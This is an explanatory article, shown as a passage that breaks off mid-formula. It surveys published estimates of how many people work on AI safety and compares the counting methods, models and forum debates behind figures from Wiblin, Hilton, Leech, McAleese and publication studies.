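# Published estimates of how many people work on AI safety

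## What is being counted, and the early figure of about 100 people

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Nobody keeps a register of the people who do it, and much of it happens inside companies and small non-profits that publish little about who does what, so the size of the field can only be estimated. Since about 2017, a handful of people have published estimates, mostly in career guides and forum posts.

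Published estimates of how many people work on AI safety differ widely. In 2017, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which careers do the most good, wrote that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. For the same organisation, Hilton (2022) estimated about 300 in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, and early the next year raised the figure to 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). McAleese (2025) estimated 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The latest and least precise figure, also from 80,000 Hours, is "only a few thousand people", in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026).

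These numbers count different things, so they don't show that the field grew twentyfold or more in nine years. Wiblin meant people who worked directly on controlling machines more intelligent than humans. The 1,100 figure counts full-time equivalents, almost half of them in governance, policy and advocacy. Qureshi's few thousand are people who focus on the most important challenges from AI, which include a dangerous group using AI to take and hold power, as well as humanity losing control to the machines.

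People make these counts mainly because of neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem already receives. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, assumed that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to its neglectedness. Wiblin's reason was that the easiest and most useful discoveries in a young field have yet to be made. The counts also influence people. Gavin Leech, a doctoral student who wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* in 2020, listed "fewer than 100" among the figures that had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on, though he had since come to think those figures were too low.

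### People, hours and kinds of risk

A headcount is the number of people who do the work, however much of their time it takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two people who each work 20 hours a week make one FTE. A count of only full-time workers would exclude them both.

The total depends on the unit being counted, as a hand count from September 2018 shows. In the thread *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, one participant reported 37 researchers with a safety focus "plus MIRI researchers", and 38 others who did safety work part-time to varying degrees. The wording leaves unclear whether the 37 include staff of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley and one of the oldest groups in the field). Leaving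 aside any additional MIRI staff, the list gives 75 people by headcount, 37 if only those with a safety focus are counted, and 56 full-time equivalents (FTE) if the part-timers spent half their week on safety.

Most of the estimators also count only work on existential risk from AI, which Hilton defines as the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. McAleese defines AI safety in the same terms and names self-driving cars and bias in AI systems as problems outside it. Wiblin made a similar distinction in 2017. His profile lists the Brookings Institution and Amnesty International among the leading centres for AI policy research, but under short-term issues, and recommends such places mainly for building skills and connections. Someone who works full time on AI and unemployment may therefore appear in none of these totals.

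Work on existential risk from AI is usually divided into technical and non-technical. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make the systems themselves safe, and McAleese includes both conceptual research and machine learning experiments. Non-technical AI safety covers governance, policy, strategy and advocacy. McAleese warned that his non-technical figure was less accurate than his technical one, partly because technical research is more clearly defined.

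Direct work is work aimed at the risk itself, as opposed to training for that work, supporting it or affecting it indirectly. This definition leaves room for disagreement, including over whether to count the people who produce the estimates. McAleese counts "meta-level" research as non-technical safety work and gives his own post about the size of the field as an example. Hilton, who was doing similar work at 80,000 Hours, said he would not count the time he spent writing his profile of AI risk, or anyone else on the staff there.

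### Whom to leave out

Every estimator needs a rule for who counts, and often has to apply it with poor information. Estimators disagree, for example, about people still in training. When a reader asked how a problem so long at the top of effective altruism's agenda could have only 300 people working on it, Hilton answered that his definitions were strict and that he left out people building skills for a safety career. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many early safety workers came from it.) McAleese counted participants in research training programmes and postgraduates studying AI safety. Including such people can greatly increase a small total. Leech mentions an 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety with 400 members, almost all of them junior.

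Whether support staff are counted matters about as much. Wiblin thought that even in a research organisation around half the staff do other necessary tasks, such as accounting, events and personnel management, so including them can double an organisation's total. 80,000 Hours calls these complementary roles. Hilton was unsure whether the operations team of an AI safety organisation works on safety, though he thought such ambiguities were much smaller than the errors in his data. He may have understated their effect, since the 2023 estimate by 80,000 Hours put about 800 people in complementary roles, with high uncertainty, which is twice its number for direct work.

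University researchers are harder to count because many study things like transparency or software verification without calling it AI safety. The survey *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed to. It excluded anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons", so it measured the AI safety community more than the work relevant to AI safety. Leech's 2020 model instead tried to credit academics for relevant work, whatever they called it.

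Safety researchers at companies are hard to count mostly because outsiders lack information. The 2017 survey estimated that Google DeepMind had three to four FTE in technical safety at the end of 2016, based on anecdotal hiring information that DeepMind had not confirmed. In the LessWrong thread, a participant from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, doubted they could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without someone to correct their mistakes. CHAI was hard to count even from the inside, because interns came for the summer, some of them stayed on, and new doctoral students arrived in August. The participant estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in 2018.

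### The figures up to 2022

Wiblin's figure of "fewer than 100" comes from an 80,000 Hours problem profile, a long article on why a problem matters and how to work on it. The website American Security Today reprinted the profile in full. Wiblin describes the people counted as "directly working on the problem". The profile's summary separates technical and strategic research from indirect contributions such as publicity, so the figure probably leaves out most outreach, but it is less clear whether it includes office staff.

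Wiblin's estimate of global spending on AI safety in 2017, $9 million, provides a rough check on the headcount. He gave both figures the same footnote, which suggests a common basis. Spread over 100 people, $9 million comes to $90,000 each for salary and overheads. The total could hardly have paid for several hundred full-time workers. This supports the order of magnitude within Wiblin's own scope, but it doesn't cover academics whose budgets he left out.

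*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* has the most concrete detail from that period. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had three to four FTE, and the survey gives 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other deep learning group. Together, these best-known technical teams had between 10 and 14 people. The survey also found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, many of them small academic projects on grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on large-scale risks. That count is consistent with a total of fewer than 100 people if most of the organisations consisted of one researcher with part of a grant.

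The next figure, from the news site Vox, is 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety. McAleese dates it to 2020, but it was published in 2018. The blog TheWAY (2018), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, reposted what is evidently the same article on 27 December 2018, including the sentence about 50 people. The web address of the Vox original contains the date 21 December 2018, as shown by the link in EA Handbook (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That post dates from November 2020, which may explain the wrong year. The correction moves one of only five early estimates by two years. The article is a secondary source for the number, since it says only that "it has been estimated" and doesn't name the estimator.

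The remaining early figures come from McAleese's list of September 2022. It cites a presentation that gave fewer than 100 people working full-time on technical alignment in 2021. It also cites a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who was arguing against the idea that the field had become saturated. Todd estimated that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 in all, up from about 30 in 2017. That would be growth of about 27 percent a year. He compared the 100 with more than 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he did not doubt that safety researchers were the smaller group.

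Todd's estimate of 30 for 2017 fits within Wiblin's "fewer than 100" for the same year, and Todd counted researchers in safety groups, while Wiblin also included strategy work. The 30 is also consistent with the 10 to 14 people in the best-known teams plus some grant-funded academics.

Two forum posts from 2022 gave higher figures. One on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that 100 to 200 people were working full-time on technical safety research, and one on LessWrong estimated about 150. McAleese wrote that by then 100 had become the generally accepted order-of-magnitude estimate. The similarity of these numbers is weaker evidence than it appears, because the people who made the estimates read the same forums and could easily have been influenced by one another's figures. Todd's multiplication of ten by ten can also give only an order of magnitude.

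From the Vox article onwards, the "about 100" figures also cover only technical researchers, and most are limited to those working full-time. McAleese's list includes a broader count, in which 450 of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement were working on AI safety in 2021. That is more than four times the figure in the presentation from the same year. Governance workers, part-timers, support staff and students could account for the difference, so the two figures may be consistent.

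### Raw lists and the AI Watch database

Other people were compiling lists of names, which were longer than the estimates. Leech gathered several of these lists in 2020. He counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI alignment research, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. An annual review of the field's output by a writer who goes by Larks covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. AI Watch, a public database, listed 778 names, though Leech said it had "lots of false positives".

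Leech's figure of 37 matches the 2018 hand count, but this means little because the two counts covered different groups. The 2018 count included researchers with a safety focus, mostly at doctoral level or above, wherever they worked. Leech counted only people who posted on one website and whose working hours he knew, so his figure is closer to a minimum. Of 94 names, he could vouch for only two in five as full-time. If a similar share of Larks's 110 worked full-time, the review would contain about 40 to 45 full-time workers, at the lower end of estimates from the time. The true share was probably higher, though, because everyone Larks counted had published within the year.

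Hilton later based the 80,000 Hours estimates on AI Watch, a site developed by Issa Rice. Work on it began in October 2017. Three other people contributed data, and one of them, Vipul Naik, provided most of the funding. According to its explanatory page, AI Watch has "no firm criteria for inclusion". Rice looks for public output on AI safety that is new or an original summary, and accepts academic papers, blog posts, Facebook posts and substantial comments on other people's posts. The site includes office managers at safety organisations but leaves out funders, because Rice expected Naik's separate database of donations to cover them.

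The rule for organisations with mixed purposes inflates the list most. When a company is trying to build general AI, or an institute studies many kinds of global catastrophe, Rice tries to list only the people who work on AI safety, and adds everyone if that isn't possible. OpenAI therefore has 363 people in the database, including engineers and communications staff. According to the site's front page, a listing is mostly a "sociological indication" of ties to the AI safety communities, not a judgement on whether a person's work makes AI safer.

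Other faults in the database come from poor upkeep. Leech noted that the last big update before his count was in 2018. When Rice last updated the front page, in June 2024, the database held 9,061 positions, and about nine in ten had neither a subject nor a relation to safety recorded. More than 6,000 had no end date, which can mean either that the person is still in the job or that no one noticed they had left. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, appears under ten organisations, and Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, appears under two.

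Adding up the staff lists therefore counts some people several times, includes others who have left, and misses people Rice never added. Hilton knew this when he made his 2022 estimate. He went through the organisations in AI Watch one at a time and guessed what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on existential risk. His central figure was 300 people, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 100 to about 1,500.

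## Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate of the academic contribution

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech tried to estimate how much these counts miss by leaving out academics who don't call their work AI safety. For example, a researcher may study robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy or unfamiliar) and never mention existential risk. Transparency research, which tries to show people what a trained system has learned, is a clearer example. Leech noted that it was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Another example is reward learning, in which a system infers what people want, such as from their behaviour, instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

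Leech compared these academics with "EA safety" (EA stands for effective altruism), his term for people at organisations like MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities, and he counted that work only as EA safety. He claimed that the remaining academics contributed at least as much as EA safety, to within an order of magnitude. He was confident that their contribution was notable but had little confidence in his specific numbers.

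Leech's argument assumes that some research that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer, and that some research on the safety of current systems will help with far more advanced ones. The weak form of the second claim, which he called the "mid-term safety hypothesis", is that at least some of this safety work will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He also gave an even weaker form, in which the help can be indirect. For instance, a list of cases where AI systems exploited badly written goals had been useful to him in talking to sceptical specialists.

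### How the model works

Leech made a top-down estimate, which means that he started with a large population and multiplied it by the share he judged relevant. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and then defined four percentages:

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
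- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety, SR, is then:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities work that happens to help with safety in both the short and the long term. The second covers work on short-term safety that also helps in the long term. Multiplying the number of academics by SR gives the academic contribution.

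Leech then assumed that adjacent academic work was 80 percent less effective than work aimed explicitly at AGI, so he counted five academics as one dedicated researcher. His reasons included paperwork, pressure to publish quickly and to conform, and academics' habit of stressing only the good effects of their work. He thought this discount was very high but chose it because he wanted a lower bound. For the same reason, he left out companies, other academic fields and the advantages of universities, such as their many senior researchers and their influence on policy.

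The table applies the model to 90,000 academics. The percentages are illustrative and are not Leech's. C is 80 percent, S is 2 percent, CS is 5 percent, and SL has two values.

| Step | SL = 20% | SL = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work that helps long-term safety (C × CS × SL) | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Short-term safety work that helps long-term safety (S × SL) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Relevant share (SR) | 1.2% | 0.3% |
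| Equivalent number of academics | 1,080 | 270 |
| After the 80% discount | 216 | 54 |

SL appears in both terms, so the formula can be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S), and the answer is proportional to SL. Nobody has measured SL, which is a judgment about how much today's safety research will matter for systems that don't exist yet. The size of academia affects the answer much less. With SL at 20 percent, replacing 90,000 with either end of Leech's range changes the answer from 216 to about 202 or 247.

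A figure of 216 would make the academic contribution about twice as large as the usual estimate of about 100 dedicated researchers at the time, and 54 would make it about half as large. Leech's claim of a similar order of magnitude holds in both cases, but it fails if SL, the relevance of the academic work, is close to zero. He wrote that it could be if short-term and long-term safety are really two separate classes of problem.

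These outputs measure amounts of work, not numbers of people. The figure of 1,080 academics could represent small parts of the work of many thousands of people. The figure of 216 also adjusts for usefulness, so adding it to a list of 100 full-time researchers would mix two units. Leech wrote that the average outputs of his model were "not to be trusted", but 80,000 Hours adapted the model for its own later estimate.

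### Whether adjacent work counts

In the first comment on the post, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris gave about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people working on something else would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that EA safety did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

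That guess implies a discount of about 96 percent for the 1,080 academics in the example, instead of 80 percent. If 100 dedicated researchers produce 70 percent of the value, everyone else produces as much as 43 such researchers would. This values academic research much less, but outsiders would still produce 30 percent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them out of the count.

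Shlegeris also objected to Leech's evidence. As a quick check on the model, Leech had listed notable academic work relevant to alignment, then named two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Shlegeris counted nine academic items from two decades and said the comparison did not fit the claim about relative productivity. Leech answered that the nine were just ones he had come across, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. This is a fair defence of the list as a set of examples, but it leaves the discount without evidence.

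Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might be an existential risk. He thought the loss might be only 10 percent, but said a loss of 98 percent wouldn't surprise him much. On the illustrative figures, a 10 percent loss leaves 972 researchers and a 98 percent loss leaves 22. He concluded that if motive matters as much as the higher figure implies, persuading academics to work on these problems for the right reasons could bring huge gains.

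A commenter who was helping to introduce AI models into hospital radiology clinics believed that over 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions revealed very little about how the models work, and so had no relevance to existential safety. If that is right, SL for this field is below 10 percent, and papers on explanation are weak evidence of a large hidden safety effort. The commenter also thought Leech had missed a lot of work at companies, which have commercial reasons to make their systems robust. Leech agreed that industry was more significant than academia.

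Another objection, raised by one reader, is that almost all EA safety research advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research is neutral or advances capabilities more. Leech's formula has no term for the harm this could do. Capabilities work that overlaps with safety can only add to the total, and in the example it makes up two-thirds of it. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is itself dangerous would want to subtract for that harm, and could get a much smaller or even negative number.

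Benjamin Todd accepted Leech's central point but said that it applies to most of the problems 80,000 Hours works on. Another commenter gave animal welfare as an example, saying that nobody would call it crowded just because many academics study animals. Todd concluded that indirect work should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety benefits from it more than other problems do. He thought counting this work probably did make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, since the effect is larger for causes that appear very small. Leech replied that the absolute level still matters to people in the field, who need to know whether thousands of capable newcomers are on the way.

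Todd's objection is about what follows from the field's size and gives no reason to doubt Leech's estimate of it. The two had similar views on priorities. When asked whether his estimate should change the ranking of AI safety, Leech answered "Probably not", because the field was still extremely small compared with the investment in capabilities. In a later comment on the responses, he said that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. He wished someone had replaced the headcount with any measure of progress on the real problem.

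### Counts of published papers

Publication data offer a partial check. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find AI safety papers in a large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312 percent over the period.

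ETO deliberately chose a very broad definition, covering anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and warned that its model sometimes selects the wrong papers. Notable clusters in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, included data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a system learns), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. The 45,000 articles average 7,500 a year, whereas Larks's review of work by the dedicated community contained about 50 paper-sized pieces for 2019.

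ETO's 2 percent is a rough estimate of one part of Leech's formula, C × CS + S, which is the share of AI research that is short-term safety work of any kind. The worked example sets this share at 6 percent. Using 2 percent instead, and keeping SL at 20 percent, gives 360 academics, or 72 after the discount. The estimate is rough because ETO counts papers from companies as well as universities, and Google is among the biggest producers. ETO's data can't be used to estimate SL, because classifying papers by topic doesn't show which of them will help with future systems.

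ETO has since extended its data to cover 2019 to 2024. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports new totals for several other fields, including nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, but no new total for AI safety.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition of AI safety. To examine whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control counted as safety. Work on robustness and explanation for narrower systems went into a separate class, so the count leaves out much of the work that Leech wanted to include. Silva found 2,182 safety papers in total. The annual number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of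 accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

Silva's safety papers make up about 3 percent of the total over the six years. ETO found a smaller share despite using a far broader definition, probably because the two studies use different denominators. ETO compares safety papers with all AI research, about a tenth of which applies AI to medicine, while Silva looks only at leading conferences, where research on the newest models is more common. A strict estimator might still question much of Silva's narrow class. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, accounts for 35 percent of it, and only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

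Leech expected academia to do more safety research over time and eventually to dwarf the EA contribution. The growth since 2020 fits the first part of that forecast. Universities also seem to produce much of the work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025, attributes 438 papers on safety and reliability to academic institutions and 255 to companies, with credit for joint papers divided among the authors. Leech had cited a report that put commercial research across all of AI at about a tenth of the academic total, so the companies' share of these papers is much larger than that report would suggest.

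### From papers to people

A count of papers can't simply be turned into a count of people. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, set out the relationship for computer science as a whole. If each paper is worth one unit of credit and its authors share that unit equally, then:

number of papers = number of authors × average credit per author

A person who is one of five authors on a single paper gets a credit of 0.2 for the year, and someone who writes two papers alone gets 2, but each counts as one author. Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors explained nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025. New authors averaged less credit than those already publishing, and many people who published in one year had stopped by a later one. Most newcomers to the computer science section of arXiv, the main site for papers not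 yet peer reviewed, had already published elsewhere. If safety research follows the same pattern, many of its new authors are established researchers spending a little of their time on a growing topic.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the closest thing to a census of safety authors. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from safety and ethics research, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled 9,634 of these authors "pure safety", meaning their papers matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords.

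Only 1,233 of those 9,634 had two or more papers in the collection. The other 87 percent appeared once in about six years, which is weak evidence that they work on safety at all, let alone full time. The 1,233 is a better guide to the number of committed researchers, but it includes people who have since left and authors who work only on robustness or explanation. It also leaves out anyone whose papers matched even one ethics keyword, and Roytburg and Miller put more than half of all authors with at least two papers in this mixed group. It is close to McAleese's 1,100 for 2025 only by coincidence, since that total also includes non-technical work.

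Converting the same data to full-time equivalents (FTE) can give a total far below 9,634. The collection contains 2,874 pure safety papers, or about 480 a year. That is about 480 FTE if a full-time researcher is credited with the equivalent of one whole paper a year, or about 960 FTE at half a paper a year. Both rates are assumptions.

Publication counts also miss people who work on safety full time. Roytburg and Miller excluded papers that had appeared only on arXiv, and their data did not yet include two of the largest machine learning conferences of 2025. Many safety researchers don't write for conferences. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, some post their findings mainly on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. They told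 him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. A former OpenAI employee said the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start.

The safety label has become more popular in universities. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. The reason Leech gave in 2020 for academics being hidden no longer applies to those who adopt the label. But a count that starts from a list of safety organisations can still easily miss them, and McAleese's 2025 list leaves many out.

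## Stephen McAleese's 2022 count of organisations

In September 2022, McAleese posted what he called an organisational estimate. He looked for every group working on AI safety, estimated how many researchers each had, and added up the results. He took the format from a table in an earlier forum post. Todd had multiplied ten by ten, but McAleese gave every group its own figure, range and confidence rating, so readers could and did dispute the count row by row.

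McAleese's technical table comes to 277 researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. He rounded this to 300 and added about 100 non-technical researchers from a shorter table, for a total of about 400. He also suggested still using 100 as a conservative order of magnitude.

### From names to full-time researchers

McAleese counted only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, but he used "researcher" for anyone who did that work, including engineers and analysts. One reader pointed out that Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, made hardly any distinction between people who thought of ideas and people who implemented them. The same reader found four research scientists and five research engineers at the Fund for Alignment Research. McAleese's figure for that organisation was 10, so counting only the scientists would have cut it by more than half.

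McAleese wrote that he would count only full-time researchers. But he wanted to measure research capacity, so his unit is in effect the full-time equivalent (FTE), and part-time researchers add to the total in proportion to their hours.

He used four kinds of evidence, which he ranked from most to least reliable:

- web pages listing an organisation's researchers
- people who worked there, whom he asked
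- publications and forum posts, which he collected with scripts
- LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees

Most of this evidence shows who is involved, not how much of their time they spend on safety. For DeepMind, McAleese collected the publications tagged as safety work and counted their distinct authors. For OpenAI, he first had to decide by hand which publications were about safety. An author might have worked on safety all year or helped with one paper for a few weeks. McAleese gave no formula for converting names into FTE, so each row is his judgement based on the evidence.

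The table shows his six largest rows and combines the other sixteen. Anthropic is an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

| Row | Estimate | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
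| Sixteen smaller rows | 105 | 54–188 | Mostly high |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 | Medium |

McAleese had high confidence in 12 of the 22 rows, but most of those are small groups with a public list of staff. The 12 rows contain 86 researchers, less than a third of the total. He was less sure of the rows with many researchers, which affect the total most.

### The 80 people in "Other"

The largest row in the table counts individuals who didn't work at any of the listed organisations. McAleese found them by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months. Some were independent researchers. Others were studying AI safety for a master's degree or doctorate, or were in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

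Without the row for students and independents, the total would be 197, with a range of 84 to 408. That is still almost twice the usual figure of 100 at the time. But the row makes up 29 percent of the full total and is the hardest to convert into full-time work.

Most people who post on the forum do so rarely. McAleese fitted a curve to six months of posts, which gives about 80 people posting once, 16 twice and 6 three times. A single post can report months of full-time research or a weekend's thinking. Trainees also complicate the count. Thomas Kwa, commenting on the estimate, thought SERI MATS had about 31 fellows that summer. If all of them were in the row, they would make up almost two-fifths of it, and a winter count could have been quite different.

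The count in this row could also be too low. It includes only people who post on one website, so it leaves out many of the academics Leech had written about two years earlier.

### What the commenters changed

McAleese built the row by hand because of an objection from Kwa. An earlier version of the table had a row for the Alignment Forum as a whole, and Kwa objected that most of its authors weren't independent. Kwa looked at who had written the top posts that year. Paul Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI, and others at DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture. All four organisations had their own rows, so Kwa concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of the top authors twice.

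McAleese had taken precautions against a different overlap, between people with accounts on the Alignment Forum and people who posted about safety on LessWrong. Two days after Kwa's comment, he replaced the Alignment Forum row. The old row had 50 people and the new one has 80, but the new one also absorbed a separate row for other groups, so the size of the double count can't be worked out from the difference.

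The estimate for CHAI depends heavily on who is included. McAleese first estimated 30 people. One reader went through CHAI's staff and found perhaps six doing recognisable alignment research. McAleese then checked the centre's website and counted 40: eight researchers and research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He settled on 25, partly because he doubted that all 40 worked there full-time and partly because some had probably already been counted on the Alignment Forum. The counts of six and 40 differ because the reader left out most of the students and judged what each researcher worked on, while McAleese started with everyone listed on the website.

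MIRI's site listed one leader and nine research staff, so McAleese cut his estimate for MIRI from 15 to 10. The reader who had questioned the CHAI estimate thought the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had about four people on technical alignment. McAleese found 12 possible names, most of them scholars and affiliates. He kept his estimate of 10 for the institute but lowered both ends of the range.

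He also deleted the rows for Meta and Google Brain, apparently of five people each, because he knew so little about them. But he moved the AI company GoodAI, with its 10 researchers, from the non-technical table to the technical one and added a group of five at MIT. In February 2023, after a reader asked about two missing academic groups, he added them with a combined five researchers.

The cuts to the CHAI and MIRI figures and the two deletions removed about 20 people from the count for named organisations, and the additions put 20 back. The corrections improved the list but barely changed its total. Only a different counting rule, such as excluding graduate students, would have changed the total much.

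Benjamin Todd also replied, saying that his Twitter estimate of 100 had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. His newer figure was 300 technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Another reader compared McAleese's list with AI Watch, the database behind Hilton's estimate of 300 earlier that year. As far as the reader could tell, AI Watch lacked Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and Apart Research, which McAleese had included.

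### Why the range is so wide

McAleese got 99 by adding the lower bounds of all 22 rows, and 558 by adding the upper bounds. He gave each row a 95 percent confidence interval, so the true number should fall below a row's lower bound about one time in forty. For the total to be as low as 99, every row would have to be at its lower bound, which would almost never happen if the errors are independent, because he will have guessed too high for some groups and too low for others.

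The standard way to combine independent errors is to take the distance from each estimate to its bound, square these distances, add them up and take the square root:

distance for the total = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₂²)

Here d₁ is the distance for one row, d₂ for the next, and so on. The result is 74 on the low side and 97 on the high side, which gives a range of about 203 to 374. This range is approximate because most of the rows' ranges extend further up than down. Squaring gives the most weight to the least certain rows, and "Other" alone accounts for almost four-fifths of the uncertainty on the low side.

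The errors probably aren't independent, though. The reader who cut CHAI to six and the Future of Humanity Institute to four was applying the same strict definition of alignment research to both. Someone who shared that definition would probably also reject many of the students and trainees in "Other". Another reader doubted that even ten people at OpenAI worked entirely on long-term risks. Someone with a broader definition would raise the counts in all these rows. If the choice of definition shifts every row in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and adding up the bounds is the right method.

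Both kinds of error occur in practice. An out-of-date staff page affects one row, while a decision about whether to count doctoral students affects many. The realistic range for the organisations in the table is therefore wider than 203 to 374 but narrower than 99 to 558. Neither range allows for organisations that McAleese didn't find. He warned that he had probably missed some and that the true figures could be higher.

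### The growth model

McAleese also wanted to know how fast the field was growing, but he had staff estimates for only one year. He filled in the past by assuming that each organisation had grown in a straight line, from zero when it was founded to its size in 2022:

researchers in year t = size in 2022 × (t − founding year) ÷ (2022 − founding year)

In this calculation, MIRI, for example, had 15 researchers and dated from 2000, so it gained about 0.7 a year. Redwood Research started in 2021 and gained all 12 of its researchers in one year. The combined total grows faster over time because new organisations keep appearing and the recent ones reach their full size quickly.

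McAleese fitted an exponential curve to these totals and found growth of 28 percent a year since 2000. The curve gives about 200 technical researchers in 2022 and reaches 1,000 by 2028. He fitted a separate curve to the number of organisations, which grew by 14 percent a year, and expected that number to double from 20 to 40 by 2029.

The 28 percent figure comes from the founding dates, the 2022 sizes and an assumption of straight-line growth, not from measurements of past hiring. For instance, the model gives DeepMind eight safety researchers in 2016, whereas the survey published in 2017 estimated three to four at the end of 2016. The model also omits groups that closed before 2022, which makes the early totals too low. It treats the Alignment Forum as an organisation that grew from nobody in 2018 to 50 people in 2022, but 2018 is when the website started, and people were doing independent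 alignment research before then.

Even so, the totals for earlier years are plausible. The formula gives about 40 technical researchers in 2017, compared with Todd's estimate of 30. The growth rate is less robust because it depends on the period. The totals grow by about 38 percent a year between 2017 and 2022, much faster than the average since 2000, when the field had only a handful of people.

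The model gives 200 researchers for 2022, while the main table gives 277 for the same year. About half of the gap comes from corrections that McAleese made to the main table but not to the one behind the model. The model's table sums to 237. It still has CHAI at 30, MIRI at 15 and the old Alignment Forum row at 50, and it lacks the groups he added later.

The other half probably comes from the formula. Applied strictly, it gives an organisation founded in 2022 zero researchers that year, because the organisation has had no time to grow. Six organisations in the table started in 2022, with 40 researchers between them. Leaving them out reduces the total from 237 to 197, very close to the model's 200. The match may be partly luck, since the 200 comes from a fitted curve, but the table is the better guide to 2022 either way.

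The choice of starting point changes the forecast. At 28 percent a year, 277 researchers would become 1,000 by late 2027. In his conclusion, McAleese instead wrote that the number would grow from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires growth of only 16 percent a year. He put the trend at between 10 and 30 percent and expected it to continue because funding had been rising, better AI would make the risk easier to take seriously, and researchers would be able to experiment on systems more like the ones they were worried about. His 2025 recount found more technical researchers than the model had predicted for that year.

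### Whether more researchers means more research

McAleese cared about headcount as a guide to how much research the field could do. To connect the two, he used Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

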